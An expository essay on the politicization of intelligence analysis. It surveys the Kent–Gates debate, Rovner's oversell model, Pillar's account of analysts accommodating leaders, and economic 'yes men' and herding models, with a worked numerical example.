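# Politicization of intelligence under pressure from policymakers

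## What politicization is and why it is hard to prove

Intelligence agencies assess what other countries can do and will probably do next, and tell leaders in time for them to act. Politicizing intelligence means bending those assessments to reflect policy preferences instead of the evidence. Leaders can do this by ordering, rewarding, or merely hinting at a particular answer. Analysts can do it too, because they guess what leaders want or because they want something themselves.

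*Politicization and Advantage* (Warner, 2019) traced the phrase "politicization of intelligence" in English-language books back only to the 1970s, after the Vietnam War had made American intelligence a subject of public dispute. In 1992 Congress wrote into law that analysis should be timely, objective and independent of political considerations.

Intelligence analysts share this problem with anyone who judges risk for a state that wants a particular answer, including safety staff in nuclear weapons programs and the government offices that now test advanced AI systems. In each case, it is easy to suspect that someone has distorted a judgment but hard to prove it.

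### From a photograph to the president

Suppose an American satellite photographs a new test stand at a missile range in a hostile country. The photograph would follow roughly the route that Robert Gates, a senior CIA official who had run the agency's analysis and would later head the whole agency, described in the 1980s in *The CIA and American Foreign Policy*. It reaches Washington as raw reporting, along with foreign newspapers, diplomats' cables and secret agents' reports. Analysts who specialize in the country or in missiles go through this material and write a draft, which reviewers then check, partly to filter out the writer's own bias. The finished report carries the agency's name, not the analyst's. In a speech passage that *How Do I Deal With Politicization?*, by Pherson and Pherson, reprints, Gates later told CIA staff that they made "a corporate product" and had to give up the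 academic habit of thinking of the work as their own.

The finished assessment can reach the president in the written briefing sent to the White House each morning, or aloud at the National Security Council, where in Gates's day the agency head or a subordinate opened nearly every meeting. The most formal route is an estimate, a forward-looking judgment agreed among several agencies. Analysts from different agencies write a National Intelligence Estimate under a senior specialist, and all the agencies contribute to the text and argue over it. Gates counted more than a hundred of these estimates in a single year. The agencies duplicate work so that a second group of analysts, answering to a different cabinet secretary, looks at any important question (The American Interest, 2013).

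Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, ran the CIA office that wrote these estimates from 1952 to 1967. In lecture notes published in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003), he described an estimate as a base of more or less solid fact with a top of "highly reasoned conjecture". In the missile case, the test stand is the base, and the judgment that the missile will probably be ready in three to five years is the top. Kent took "probable" to mean odds of about three to one, which leaves one chance in four that the judgment is wrong. He noticed that readers soon forgot that chance and treated the estimate as a yes or a no.

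Conjecture is the easiest part of an intelligence assessment to distort. A photographed test stand is hard to deny, but an estimate of "three to five years" can become "possibly within two" without anyone lying.

### Bent, ignored or just wrong

Rovner (2008), in the political science dissertation *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, defined politicization as the manipulation of estimates to reflect policy preferences, and carefully distinguished it from other problems between leaders and their agencies. The definition covers two forms, which differ in where the manipulation starts.

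Top-down politicization starts with leaders. Suppose the president has announced that the missile will be ready within a year. White House aides telephone the head of the agency, call the draft unhelpful and ask for another look. After the third look, the text reads "possibly within a year". Rovner calls this direct politicization because the leader's people intervene to change a specific conclusion, and uses the same term when leaders appoint pliant officials who will supply the answer. If the aides never ask for a change, but welcome every mention of one year and frown at every longer estimate, the politicization is indirect. They are tacitly signaling the answer they want, with an implied reward or punishment.

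Bottom-up politicization starts with analysts, without a request or any sign of displeasure from policymakers. For example, an analyst who has heard the president's speech might expect a fight over an estimate of "three to five years" and write "possibly within a year" to avoid it. An analyst who thinks the president's policy is reckless could just as easily skew the estimate the other way and write "no sooner than five years".

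In one case from the Vietnam War, analysts bent their judgments toward their own views. Warner recounts that from 1965 to 1970, CIA economists insisted that North Vietnam was not moving arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, because Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, would not allow it. They maintained this position as contrary evidence accumulated, and changed it only when the officers who had overthrown Sihanouk supplied proof. A CIA historian later interviewed surviving participants and found that some had believed the US military wanted to extend the war into Cambodia and had been determined not to give it an excuse.

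The line between the two forms is blurry. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* summarizes a list by Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence. The list includes leaders who react badly to unwelcome conclusions so often that analysts start altering later reports. The leader sends a signal, perhaps unintentionally, but the analysts make the changes. It seems fair to call this indirect pressure if the leader knew how analysts would respond, but outsiders rarely learn what the leader knew.

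Neglecting intelligence may be foolish, but it differs from politicizing it because the leader ignores the assessment without distorting it. Richard Nixon, who thought the CIA was full of hostile liberals, stopped reading the daily intelligence summary and rarely met the agency's director.

Cherry-picking, where a leader quotes only the assessments that suit them, may or may not be politicization. Rovner distinguishes the cases by the leader's purpose. He considers it a form of neglect if the leader just wants a supporting paper to cite, but politicization if the leader is trying to teach the agencies which answers are acceptable. The distinction makes sense, though it depends on motive, and cherry-picking may teach the agencies the same thing even if the leader doesn't intend it to.

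Rovner also describes "excessive harmony," in which analysts and leaders agree so comfortably that neither side tests the other. Before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence had a well-placed Egyptian source and a theory based on that source's reports. The theory, known as the Concept, was that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers and Scud missiles, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israeli leaders trusted the theory as much as the analysts did, and no one had pressured anyone to accept it. Front-line commanders issued warnings from September 24, but Israel took its first steps toward mobilizing only on October 5, the day before the war began.

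Wrong estimates are often honest errors. In September 1962 the American agencies reasoned from past Soviet caution that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba, but the missiles were already on their way. Kent, whose office had produced the estimate, later asked the government's four leading Soviet experts what they had thought at the time, and according to Davis all four admitted they had agreed with it. So an estimate can be badly wrong, and match what the leader's own advisers already think, without anyone having distorted it to please them. An analyst who does shade a judgment to please the boss may also turn out, by luck, to be right.

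### How close analysts should stand to leaders

If leaders bend assessments, the obvious remedy is to keep them away from the analysts. Kent made the classic case for this in his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, drawing on his own experience. Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* reports that Kent resigned from the State Department in 1946 after it broke up a wartime research staff and scattered the analysts among the policy bureaus, where they worked directly for the officials making policy. Kent thought good administration could cure some of the resulting troubles, such as bosses who wasted analysts' time on trivia, but not the tendency of analysis to drift toward the boss's wishes and fears. In his view, analysts had enough difficulty getting hard questions right without also worrying about which answer their boss would like. He therefore wanted intelligence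 to have its own administration, separate from the policymakers it served.

Gates became the best-known voice on the other side. As head of CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, he wanted analysts "down in the trenches with the policymakers". He argued that people who don't know what decision is pending, or who is making it, can't write anything useful about it. In *Guarding Against Politicization*, a speech to CIA staff, Gates (1992) warned, in a line that Rovner quotes, that analysts who ignore what policymakers care about produce work that plays no part in policy.

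Rovner points out that Kent and Gates held more mixed views than their reputations suggest. Kent wrote in the same 1949 book that intelligence exists for the sake of action, that analysts must seek guidance from the people they serve, and that being too far from them is a greater danger than being too close. Gates cited Kent as an early advocate of closer contact, but he also wanted a firm defense of analysts' independence, which he called one of the hardest jobs an intelligence manager has. CIA staff still sometimes treated the two men's views as directly opposed. Davis, who taught a course for experienced analysts in the mid-1980s, recalls students regularly invoking Kent's name to resist Gates's reforms.

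In later years Kent moved somewhat closer to his reputation, stressing independence more and guidance less. He warned a colleague that analysts who "go downtown" would end up serving "power rather than truth". The remaining disagreement is over how much risk of bending to policymakers analysts should accept in order to be read, though neither man thought they should avoid that risk entirely.

Gates also argued that separation protects analysts from the leader's preferences but not from their own, a point often missing from the case for distance. By his account, when Secretary of State Alexander Haig declared that the Soviets were behind international terrorism, CIA analysts set out to prove him wrong, and their early drafts left out well-documented Soviet help to terrorist groups and their sponsors. Gates was a party to these quarrels, so his account deserves some skepticism. The case of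 the Sihanoukville economists is better evidence for the same point.

### The missing comparison

In the missile example, the published estimate might read "possibly within a year" because an aide forced the change, because a nervous analyst volunteered it, or because an honest analyst looked again at the photographs and noticed fuel trucks. The wording is the same in all three cases. Showing politicization requires knowing what the analysts would have written without the pressure, which nobody can observe because they wrote the estimate only once, under the conditions they had.

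Real disputes get stuck on what the analysis would have said without political influence. During the American Civil War, Allan Pinkerton gave General George McClellan ever larger counts of the Confederate army, which suited McClellan because he did not want to advance. Rovner notes that Pinkerton had political ambitions that McClellan could further, but Pinkerton's counting method was also bad enough to inflate the numbers by itself. The quarrel over Gates in the 1980s raised the same problem. Gates edited drafts closely and sent many back. His defenders saw a manager demanding rigor from sloppy writers, while some analysts were convinced that only hawkish papers got through. Both sides agreed about the editing but disagreed about what the papers would have looked like under a manager with no preferences.

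Politicization is hard to prove even when participants admit to a motive. Participants in the Sihanoukville case did so, but the CIA's historian could conclude only that policy preferences had "reinforced" an existing intellectual bias. No one knows how far off the judgment would have been without those preferences.

Accusations and denials of politicization prove little by themselves, since the people who make them usually have a stake. Warner applies this caution both to presidents who accuse analysts of slanting intelligence and to analysts who accuse presidents of the same, and adds that politicians sometimes make the charge simply because it helps them in a policy fight. People inside the agencies also use the word loosely. CIA's *Tensions in Analyst Policymaker Relations* describes analysts who accuse colleagues of politicization for trying to address a policymaker's concerns.

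Rovner's way through is to put four questions to each case:

- Is there a paper trail of leaders pressing for particular findings?
- Do several sources independently report pressure, and not just one aggrieved analyst?
- Did the agencies suddenly abandon their normal methods, especially in the middle of a particular estimate?
- Did the final text go out of its way to hide doubt or disagreement that didn't suit the policy?

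Rovner regards a strong paper trail as the most compelling evidence and also the rarest, because leaders know that exposure would harm them. Without one, Rovner counts a case as politicization only if the answer to all three of the other questions is yes. This rule is sensible but weaker than it looks, because a single innocent cause can produce all three answers. An honest reformer who thinks the analysts have become lax will change their methods, demand firmer conclusions and annoy many of them.

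The rule also misses analysis that was never written, because there is no draft to compare. Pherson and Pherson think self-censorship is the most widespread form of politicization. They consider it worse to drop a topic because the leader won't like the answer than to sugarcoat the answer.

Researchers can't observe what an assessment would have said without political pressure, so all their evidence is a substitute for that comparison. Archives come closest for a single document. If the drafts survive, historians can compare the text from before and after a policymaker intervened, as they have done with the Vietnam-era dispute over enemy troop numbers. But agencies tend to release such papers decades later, and a remark in a corridor leaves no written record. Researchers can also use another year or country as the case without pressure, although it always differs in other ways too. Rovner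 compares cases in this way to test the theory that leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they have committed themselves in public and face strong opposition at home.

Official inquiries can access secret files and question the people involved while memories are fresh. But those people still have careers to protect, and some may not know that they adjusted their judgments to suit policymakers. Testimony and surveys can reveal pressure that left no record, as well as patterns across many assessments. The Intercept (2024) reported on a study by the RAND Corporation, a Pentagon-backed research organization, which drew on interviews with nearly a dozen current and former officials and found that analysts tilted their assessments toward presidents of both parties. If that is right, it counts against the idea that the tilt comes only from analysts' own ideology, but the study can't show how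 far any given estimate moved.

Only experiments create the missing comparison directly. A researcher gives two groups the same evidence, tells one group what the audience hopes to hear, and measures the difference between their answers. But participants may have nothing to lose by disagreeing, unlike an analyst speaking to a president.

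## Theories of pressure from above and accommodation from below

No law requires a president to read an intelligence estimate, let alone agree with it. Presidents also come into office with their own views and with friends and advisers who bring them information, a point Rovner made again in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011). Ignoring an unwelcome estimate has few consequences for a president, while pressing the agencies to rewrite it risks a scandal. Rovner therefore starts by asking why leaders would try to change an estimate at all.

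People with strong beliefs tend to discount evidence against those beliefs, so a leader may well ignore an unwelcome estimate, but psychology doesn't explain why the leader would want a different one.

### The oversell model

In Rovner's oversell model, leaders want intelligence estimates that they can show to other people. Elected leaders have to sell their policies at home, and admitting that a threat is uncertain or that a remedy may only half work makes that harder. So they exaggerate, and one way they do this is by presenting a united front of generals, diplomats and intelligence chiefs.

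In the missile example, the agencies estimate in their draft that the missile is three to five years away, but the president wants to tell the country it is one year away.

In the model, presidents apply pressure only if they suspect that the agencies disagree with them, because a president who is confident of the agencies' support has nothing to change. Suspicion alone is enough, so a president who thinks the CIA is full of political opponents may start pressuring it before it has written anything about the missile.

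Next, the president publicly commits to a policy in a speech about the missile. Before the speech, the president could read the draft estimate and quietly adjust the policy. Afterward, backing down looks weak, and pressing on against the government's own experts looks irrational. A revised estimate avoids both problems.

The president also needs to face serious opposition, because nobody has to defend a commitment that everyone likes. Rovner calls a domestic group that can wreck a policy or a leader's career a critical constituency, and he lists four kinds:

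- **The public** can vote the leader out, or withdraw its support from one policy or a whole program.
- **The leader's party** can withhold money and organization, or back a rival for the nomination.
- **The legislature** can cut budgets, block new laws and refuse to approve treaties.
- **A single-issue group** can divide the party or the government and turn the public against a policy. Its members care intensely about one thing, which gives it more influence than its size suggests.

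Rovner holds that politicization requires both the commitment and the critical constituency. He expects direct politicization when the commitment is firm and the opposition dangerous, because the leader has no time to rely on hints. He expects indirect politicization when the commitment is looser or the opposition is manageable.

Leaders in this position turn to intelligence because secret information is persuasive. The White House can tell a doubting senator that the best evidence is classified, and the senator can't rebut evidence that he can't see. Intelligence agencies also have a reputation for staying out of politics. Rovner points to two assessments that leaked in 2006, one concluding that American forces had little control over Iraq's Anbar province and the other that the Iraq war was helping terrorists recruit. People had been arguing both points in public for months, but the leaks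 made the front pages because official agencies now agreed. This shows that an agency's endorsement impresses editors, but it is weaker evidence that the endorsement changes voters' minds.

Leaders who use intelligence to sell a policy have a reason to want its caveats removed, because "probably", "three to five years" and a footnote recording one agency's dissent all make a speech less persuasive. Rovner adds that using intelligence this way becomes less effective with repetition, since agencies that regularly appear as advocates lose the reputation for detachment that made their support useful.

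Rovner says it would count against his model if leaders politicized intelligence before they had committed themselves, on obscure questions, or with no organized opposition. These are real tests, but two of them are imprecise. He allows that a leader may start dropping hints shortly before a planned announcement, which makes it harder to tell whether the pressure came before the commitment. And since somebody opposes almost every policy in a democracy, a historian who already knows that a leader applied pressure can usually find a critical constituency to explain it. The test is fair only if the historian measures the opposition, using polls, hearings and challenges within the party, before looking at how the leader treated the agencies.

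### Rival explanations

Rovner compares his model with four other explanations of pressure from above, one of which is personal closeness. An intelligence chief who belongs to the leader's inner circle will want to stay in it, and a former chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee warned that the excitement of this "magic circle" makes objectivity impossible in a crisis. A chief who helps carry out a policy also gains a stake in its success. Some commentators raised this worry in 1998, when CIA director George Tenet took part in Israeli-Palestinian peace talks. If closeness is the cause, politicization should occur mostly under chiefs who see the leader often.

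Organizational closeness depends on where an agency sits in the government. American military intelligence services work directly for the people who use their reports, while the CIA has its own headquarters outside Washington. British intelligence is more entangled with policymaking than American intelligence. If closeness leads to politicization, estimates on the same question should be more politicized in Britain than in the United States, and more politicized in the military services than at the CIA. Rovner objects that closeness gives leaders an opportunity but no motive. That seems right, because closeness can't explain why a leader who has had analysts nearby for years starts pressing them in a particular month.

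A third explanation is dependence. Agencies want money, autonomy and prestige, and a leader who controls these can threaten to take them away. Pressure should therefore be strongest when an agency most needs a protector, for instance after a scandal. Rovner cites historians who used similar reasoning to explain why Air Force intelligence gave higher estimates of Soviet strategic forces than other agencies did during the Cold War. The Air Force needed a large threat to justify its missiles and bombers, and it promoted analysts who reported one, which did not require pressure from a president.

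The last rival explanation is that a leader who has made a decision with serious consequences may want emotional support. Rovner considers this explanation for Lyndon Johnson's behavior over Vietnam. If it is correct, pressure should rise and fall with the leader's anxiety, and private agreement should be enough to relieve that anxiety. Private agreement is nearly useless under the oversell model, because the leader needs something to show other people.

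Rovner tried these explanations on paired cases from Vietnam, the Soviet missile estimates and Iraq, and found the oversell model the most satisfying.

### Accommodation without an order

All five explanations assume that someone at the top, or at least in the analysts' chain of command, wants to apply pressure. Paul Pillar, who spent 28 years at the CIA and was the senior intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, thinks this misses most of the problem. His *The Perils of Politicization* argues that direct pressure is uncommon and often fails, because analysts know it is improper and resist. Usually, knowing what leaders would like to hear is enough to skew analysts' work, and they can learn that from public speeches.

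Pillar describes how this knowledge turns into pressure. An agency chief who brings unwelcome judgments to the White House may hear that he isn't a team player, stop getting invited to meetings, or lose his job. His discomfort spreads down through the agency. Praise also creates pressure, because analysts treasure compliments from senior policymakers, and these tend to go to papers that support the policy.

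Layers of review add to the effect. A manager who expects trouble over a draft demands more proof and sends it back more often. In the missile case, a draft estimating that the missile is "three to five years" away might come back twice with queries, while one that says "possibly within a year" goes straight through. Each query may be reasonable, but the review is biased because only one draft receives them. Analysts soon learn which kind of paper gets through more easily.

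Slight pressure can be enough to sway analysts because the evidence on hard questions rarely points strongly either way. In August 1964 analysts at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had to judge whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers for a second time in the Gulf of Tonkin. An agency historian later called the question an "analytic coin toss". The Johnson administration wanted to announce an attack, the analysts reported one, and later research suggests they were wrong. Pillar's reading is plausible, but on questions that close, analysts under no pressure would also reach the answer leaders want about half the time, so it would take a run of such cases to show a bias.

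Leaders can also shape what analysts write by repeatedly asking the same question. Pillar's example is the George W. Bush administration's requests for any links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. However careful the answers were, they added up to a large amount of material, and policymakers easily forget that the amount reflects their own requests.

Agencies also can't resist pressure on every issue. Pillar compares their capacity for bureaucratic fights to a limited supply of fuel, which an embarrassing mistake depletes. After the agencies wrongly judged that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba, CIA director John McCone had less standing in the Kennedy White House. A few months later he received a pessimistic draft estimate on Vietnam and sent it back, telling the analysts to heed officials who were more optimistic. They revised it, and McCone apologized when events bore out the original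 draft. This is better evidence than the Tonkin case because the judgment changed after a known intervention. It also shows how much the labels depend on perspective, since what the White House could see as accommodation by McCone was pressure to his analysts.

The same ambiguity lets people draw opposite lessons from Pillar's work. A critic in The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* read an earlier article of his on Iraq and concluded that the agencies had politicized themselves. The critic reasoned that investigators had found no pressure from the administration and that welcome reports had just passed review more easily. That fairly describes who made the accommodation, but it doesn't clear the leaders if managers treated drafts unequally because they feared the leaders' reaction.

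Pillar's theory is hard to refute, a weakness that Rovner's mostly avoids. Pillar would be surprised if leaders' preferences had no influence on most intelligence judgments, but he also thinks very few cases can be proved. He even counts deference to popular beliefs as politicization. Economists have modeled the underlying incentive mathematically, which at least forces them to state when it should be strong and when it should disappear.

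### Analysts with policies of their own

Analysts may also slant their work to suit their own preferences, as the Sihanoukville economists did. John Gentry, a former CIA analyst, thinks this has become a much larger problem. His book *Neutering the CIA*, quoted in the Washington Times (2023), argues that partisan activism against a sitting president has become established in parts of the agencies since 2016. In *The Cultural Politicization of Intelligence*, Gentry blames the diversity policies of Presidents Obama and Biden. He argues that these policies rewarded group membership over ability, made dissenters afraid to speak candidly and changed what staff take for granted. He thinks analysts who all share an outlook will see it as the truth rather than a bias.

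Most of Gentry's evidence concerns hiring, leaks and public statements by retired officials, not distorted assessments. He acknowledges that he has less information about the effect on analysis. His one clear example is Obama's insistence on the term "violent extremism", without mention of Islam, which Gentry says still skews work on terrorism. But that began with a president's preference, so if it did distort analysis, it is a better example of top-down politicization that became habit.

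Several scholars discussed Gentry's argument in a set of short journal essays that included Barrett's *Retired intelligence leaders versus President Trump*. Mark Stout, a former intelligence analyst, pointed out that nobody knew whether outspoken retirees thought like serving officers, or whether analysts' politics affected what they wrote. He also noted that analysts lean toward pessimism, which any president could mistake for hostility. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, described CIA analysts as disproportionately liberal, but Stout saw little evidence for that. Robert Jervis, also a Columbia political scientist, thought that analysts with any liberal bias would face pressure not to write papers that contradict the administration's policies. If so, the incentives that Pillar describes still apply to biased analysts.

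Pillar expects analysts' own politics to matter less than leaders' preferences, because an analyst's private opinions don't set the agenda for a whole government and analysts' self-respect depends on being objective. Warner replies that leaders also harm themselves when they distort intelligence, yet they do it anyway. Self-respect may not protect analysts much against a bias they can't see. The CIA paper on relations with policymakers describes analysts who work to minimize the influence of their own politics and even deny that it exists.

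### The price of relevance

Betts thinks some politicization is worth having. According to Warner, Betts concedes that the term is "a fighting word" but argues that milder forms of politicization bring important questions to the people who must decide them. Analysts should therefore present their work in a way that engages policymakers' concerns. For example, if the president is deciding whether to buy missile defenses this year, a paper on a foreign missile should begin with when it might be ready and leave the engineering of the test stand for later. But Betts holds that policy must never determine the analysts' judgment.

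Betts's rule on how analysts may package estimates is harder to follow than it sounds. Pillar notes that wording and placement can reverse a paper's message while leaving every judgment intact. "The missile is probably three to five years away, though one year is possible" and "The missile could be ready within a year, though three to five is more likely" give the same odds, but a busy reader will remember them differently. A sensible version of the rule would let analysts package an estimate however they like as long as the reader comes away with the same odds.

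Betts also observes that each side accuses the other of politicization. The Los Angeles Times' *It's no secret*, an opinion piece that accused the CIA of selective leaking and of choosing outside contacts to suit its politics, traced policymakers' complaints of this kind to the agency's creation in 1947. Both sides made the charge in 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, fired the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, which produces formal intelligence estimates, and his deputy. The council had written an assessment that undercut the legal basis for deporting Venezuelan migrants. Just Security reported that an aide to Gabbard said the two had been removed for "politicizing intelligence", while critics saw the firings as an attempt to impose a policy line. Betts (2025), in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, judged that the administration's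 abuses far outweighed any lapses by intelligence officers, but he doubted that either side would accept the other's reading of the evidence.

These firings also connect theories about leaders with theories about analysts. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst who also served in the White House, treats Rovner's oversell dynamic as the common cause of politicization. Curlee adds retaliation as a separate form, aimed at the workforce more than at any one estimate. A leader who punishes analysts for one conclusion gives all the others a reason to anticipate what the leader wants to hear, even on subjects the leader has never mentioned. Betts explains that this matters especially at the CIA because the agency doesn't belong to a policy department such as State or Defense. Its analysts could traditionally contradict those departments without hurting their careers, and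 he thinks that protection now seems to be gone.

The deportation case fits the oversell model only loosely. The administration had a public commitment and an unhelpful assessment, but the assessment hurt it in court, and courts are not among Rovner's four constituencies. One could easily broaden his definition to include them, but each such expansion makes the model harder to refute.

### What would separate the theories

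Rovner and Pillar can both be right, because Rovner mainly explains when leaders pressure analysts and Pillar mainly explains what analysts do without that pressure. Their predictions differ on issues that a leader has never discussed in public and on which the leader faces no opposition. For example, a president might privately favor one view of an obscure border dispute. Rovner would expect the president to leave the intelligence estimate alone, while Pillar would expect the estimate to drift toward the president's view if the analysts knew it.

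Estimates that cause little public controversy are therefore the best cases for testing the two theories, but they are also the hardest to study because hardly anyone leaks or investigates them. Most cases scholars know about come from public fights. This biases the evidence toward the oversell model, since a sample of controversies will naturally suggest that controversy causes politicization.

Comparing surviving drafts can show that someone intervened to change an assessment. It can't show that an analyst anticipated an unfavorable reaction and slanted the first draft to avoid it, because the drafts would contain no later change to find. Records of the review process could still show the unequal treatment that Pillar describes, if reviewers returned unwelcome drafts more often than welcome ones with equally good evidence.

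A change of president helps to distinguish anticipation from analysts' own politics. Analysts who are trying to please should change their judgments when the new president wants something different, while analysts pursuing their own policy should not. The Sihanoukville economists held the same view from 1965 to 1970, under both Johnson and Nixon, which is consistent with pursuing their own policy. But they could also have been stubborn, and the test doesn't work when the analysts and both presidents agree.

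Jervis proposed a more direct test. If analysts were trying to please the Bush administration, he reasoned, their judgments should have moved toward what it wanted, but on Iraq's supposed links to terrorism they never did. Nexon, a political scientist, disputes this test in *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*. He argues that officials choose which disputes to pursue, so they can resist pressure on terrorism and still yield on Iraq's weapons. Pillar makes a similar point from his experience inside the agencies, where he recalls that the disputes over terrorism left analysts less willing to raise doubts about the weapons.

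Nexon's objection is sound, but it could explain any result, because agreement with policymakers would count as bending and resistance as a well-chosen fight. Testing it requires saying beforehand which fights analysts would expect to win, presumably those where the evidence is strong. Analysts under pressure would then hold their ground where the evidence is strong and give way where it is weak, while honest analysts with weak evidence would err both toward and away from what policymakers want.

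## Formal models of the analyst who tells the boss what the boss believes

Pillar describes how analysts come to anticipate what leaders want, but not how far their estimates will shift as a result or what would prevent this. Economists have models that answer both questions, although they reduce the agency to one boss and one worker. The best known, from Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), shows that workers can have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion even when the supervisor wants only the truth.

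### Paying for agreement

Suppose a boss asks an analyst to estimate the size of an enemy army. The harder the analyst works, the smaller the likely error in the evidence, but the boss can't see how hard the analyst works. The boss also has private information about the army's size, perhaps from a friend in the field. Neither will ever learn the true number.

The boss therefore can't pay for a correct answer and can only compare the report with their own private signal. In Prendergast's model, as described in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013), the worker earns the reward when the report is close enough to the manager's own estimate. This is a sensible way to reward effort, even if it looks like vanity. Both signals are about the same army, so a careful analyst will come close to the boss's signal more often than a careless one.

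The scheme even produces honest reports as long as the analyst has no idea what the boss's signal is, because the analyst's best guess at what the boss has seen is then also the best guess at the truth. But if the analyst picks up a hint, such as a remark in a meeting, the report most likely to earn the reward shifts toward that hint. This happens even though the boss doesn't want it and the analyst has no stake in the number and no desire to flatter. *Why Yes Men*, an essay on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, adds that the analyst may also put effort into finding out what the boss thinks, which is wasted if the boss wants to know about the army.

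### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers but resembles a real dispute over enemy troop numbers in Vietnam. An analyst's evidence indicates 450,000 enemy fighters, with a typical error of 50,000. The boss has a private signal with a typical error of 80,000. The analyst hasn't seen that signal but has a hint that it is about 290,000, and the hint typically differs from the signal by 60,000. Nobody has prior information about the true number, and the errors are independent.

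The standard way to combine such readings is to weight each by one over its squared error. As a reading of the army, the hint contains both the boss's error and its own, so its squared error is 80² + 60² = 10,000. The squared error of the analyst's evidence is 50² = 2,500. The evidence is therefore four times as precise, so it gets four-fifths of the weight.

The weights change if the analyst is trying to match the boss. The hint differs from the boss's signal only by the hint's own error, which has a variance of 60² = 3,600. The analyst's evidence differs from the boss's signal by both the analyst's error and the boss's, which have a combined variance of 50² + 80² = 8,900. The hint therefore gets 8,900/12,500 of the weight, or about 71 percent.

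| What the analyst is estimating | Weight on the evidence (450) | Weight on the hint (290) | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true number | 0.80 | 0.20 | 418 |
| The boss's signal | 0.288 | 0.712 | about 336 |

The move from 450 to 418 is honest, because the boss's signal is information that a good analyst should give some weight, but the further move to 336 is shading. An outsider who saw the analyst's files and the final report would see only the drop from 450 to 336, and would need to know how reliable each source was to tell how much of it was learning and how much was shading.

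A boss who understands that the analyst is tempted to shade the report can try to correct for it, but doesn't know exactly which hint the analyst picked up. An honest report would cut the boss's error from 80 to about 44. The shaded report cuts it only to about 71, even if the boss knows the analyst's weights and adjusts for them perfectly.

Better evidence would hardly improve the report. If the analyst's error fell from 50 to 10, the honest estimate would be about 448, but the report that best matches the boss would still be only 347. The reward depends on what the boss has seen, and even excellent evidence about the army doesn't reveal the boss's mistakes. So the idea that analysts resist pressure where the evidence is strong applies only if they can show the boss that evidence. They can do so with a photograph of a test stand but not with an expert's feel for scattered reports.

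### Buying honesty with weaker incentives

Prendergast finds that firms may do better to drop incentive pay so that their workers report honestly. A flat salary removes the analyst's reason to match the boss's opinion, but also the reason to work hard. In the example, suppose the flat salary makes the analyst careless, so that the error in the evidence rises from 50 to 90. An honest report would still leave the boss with an error of about 63, less than the 71 left by a diligent analyst who shades the report toward the boss's opinion. If the error in the evidence rose to 150, the boss's error would be about 74, and the bonus would be the better choice.

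Shrinking the bonus wouldn't change the report in this example, because 336 is the best match whether the bonus is large or small. A smaller bonus would help if the analyst disliked shading, because it would be less likely to outweigh that dislike. Prendergast also expects conformity to push decisions to the top of an organization, which makes sense if reports from below mostly repeat what leaders already believe.

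The salary result is hard to apply to intelligence agencies, because the rewards Pillar describes there are access and praise. Promotion is another reward, and *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, by Nyman and Cummins, argues that competition for it can also produce yes men, especially when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterward. In their model, the firm may respond by increasing the raise that comes with promotion, the opposite of Prendergast's remedy. How strong incentives should be seems to depend heavily on the details of the contest.

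*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz 2000) shows that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty, so the boss doesn't have to choose between them. In the example, one way to do this might be for the analyst to report both numbers, 450 and 290, and for the boss to do the weighting. The boss then pays according to how close the weighted figure, 336, comes to the private signal, but uses the 450 for the decision. The analyst gains nothing by misreporting either number. However, an intelligence agency using this scheme would have to write down what it thinks the president believes, and the president would have to stick to the payment rule.

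A simpler remedy is for the boss to hide the signal. De Bettignies and Zabojnik find that a manager may also want to do this because a worker who already has the manager's information may put less effort into finding more. But sharing the information helps the worker avoid searching where the manager has already looked.

Overcoming Bias objects to Prendergast's model on the grounds that real bosses often make their opinions clear instead of hiding them. According to the blog, they do so because most bosses answer to someone else, who will think less of a boss whose subordinates disagree. Presidents in Rovner's oversell model have the same reason to let analysts know which number would help.

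### Protecting a reputation

Analysts may also shade a report out of concern for their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modeled managers who want the labor market to think they are able. Under some conditions, these managers copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information. In the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains that smart managers all see part of the same truth while dumb ones see unrelated noise, so agreeing with others makes a manager look smart. A manager who is wrong along with everyone else can also share the blame.

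Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that herding doesn't require smart managers to see the same things, except in degenerate cases. Someone who contradicts a well-supported view will probably turn out to be wrong, and that alone can damage their reputation. So when several American agencies study the same question, the second agency's agreement may add very little if it has seen the first one's answer.

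In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considered advisers who want to seem unbiased rather than clever. One of his examples is a Cold War analyst who favors better relations with Cuba but isn't soft on communism. Suppose, with invented numbers, the boss thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the analyst is unbiased and a 20 percent chance that the analyst is a sympathizer who would recommend better relations whatever the evidence. Suppose also that an unbiased analyst's evidence is right three times out of four.

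If straight analysts always report what they find, a recommendation against better relations raises the boss's trust to 100 percent, because a sympathizer would never make it. A recommendation in favor lowers trust to 50 percent if it turns out wrong, and to 75 percent even if it turns out right, because sympathizers are sometimes right too. An analyst who wants to be heard on later questions therefore has a reason to recommend against better relations whatever the evidence, even if the analyst shares the boss's aims exactly.

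The boss can also work this out, and so learns less from a recommendation against. Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the advice conveys nothing. The boss allows for the analyst's caution, so decisions don't become slanted on average, but the information is lost. This can happen without the boss demanding a particular answer. Nixon's belief that the CIA was full of hostile liberals is the kind of suspicion that could make a loyal analyst hold back a dovish finding.

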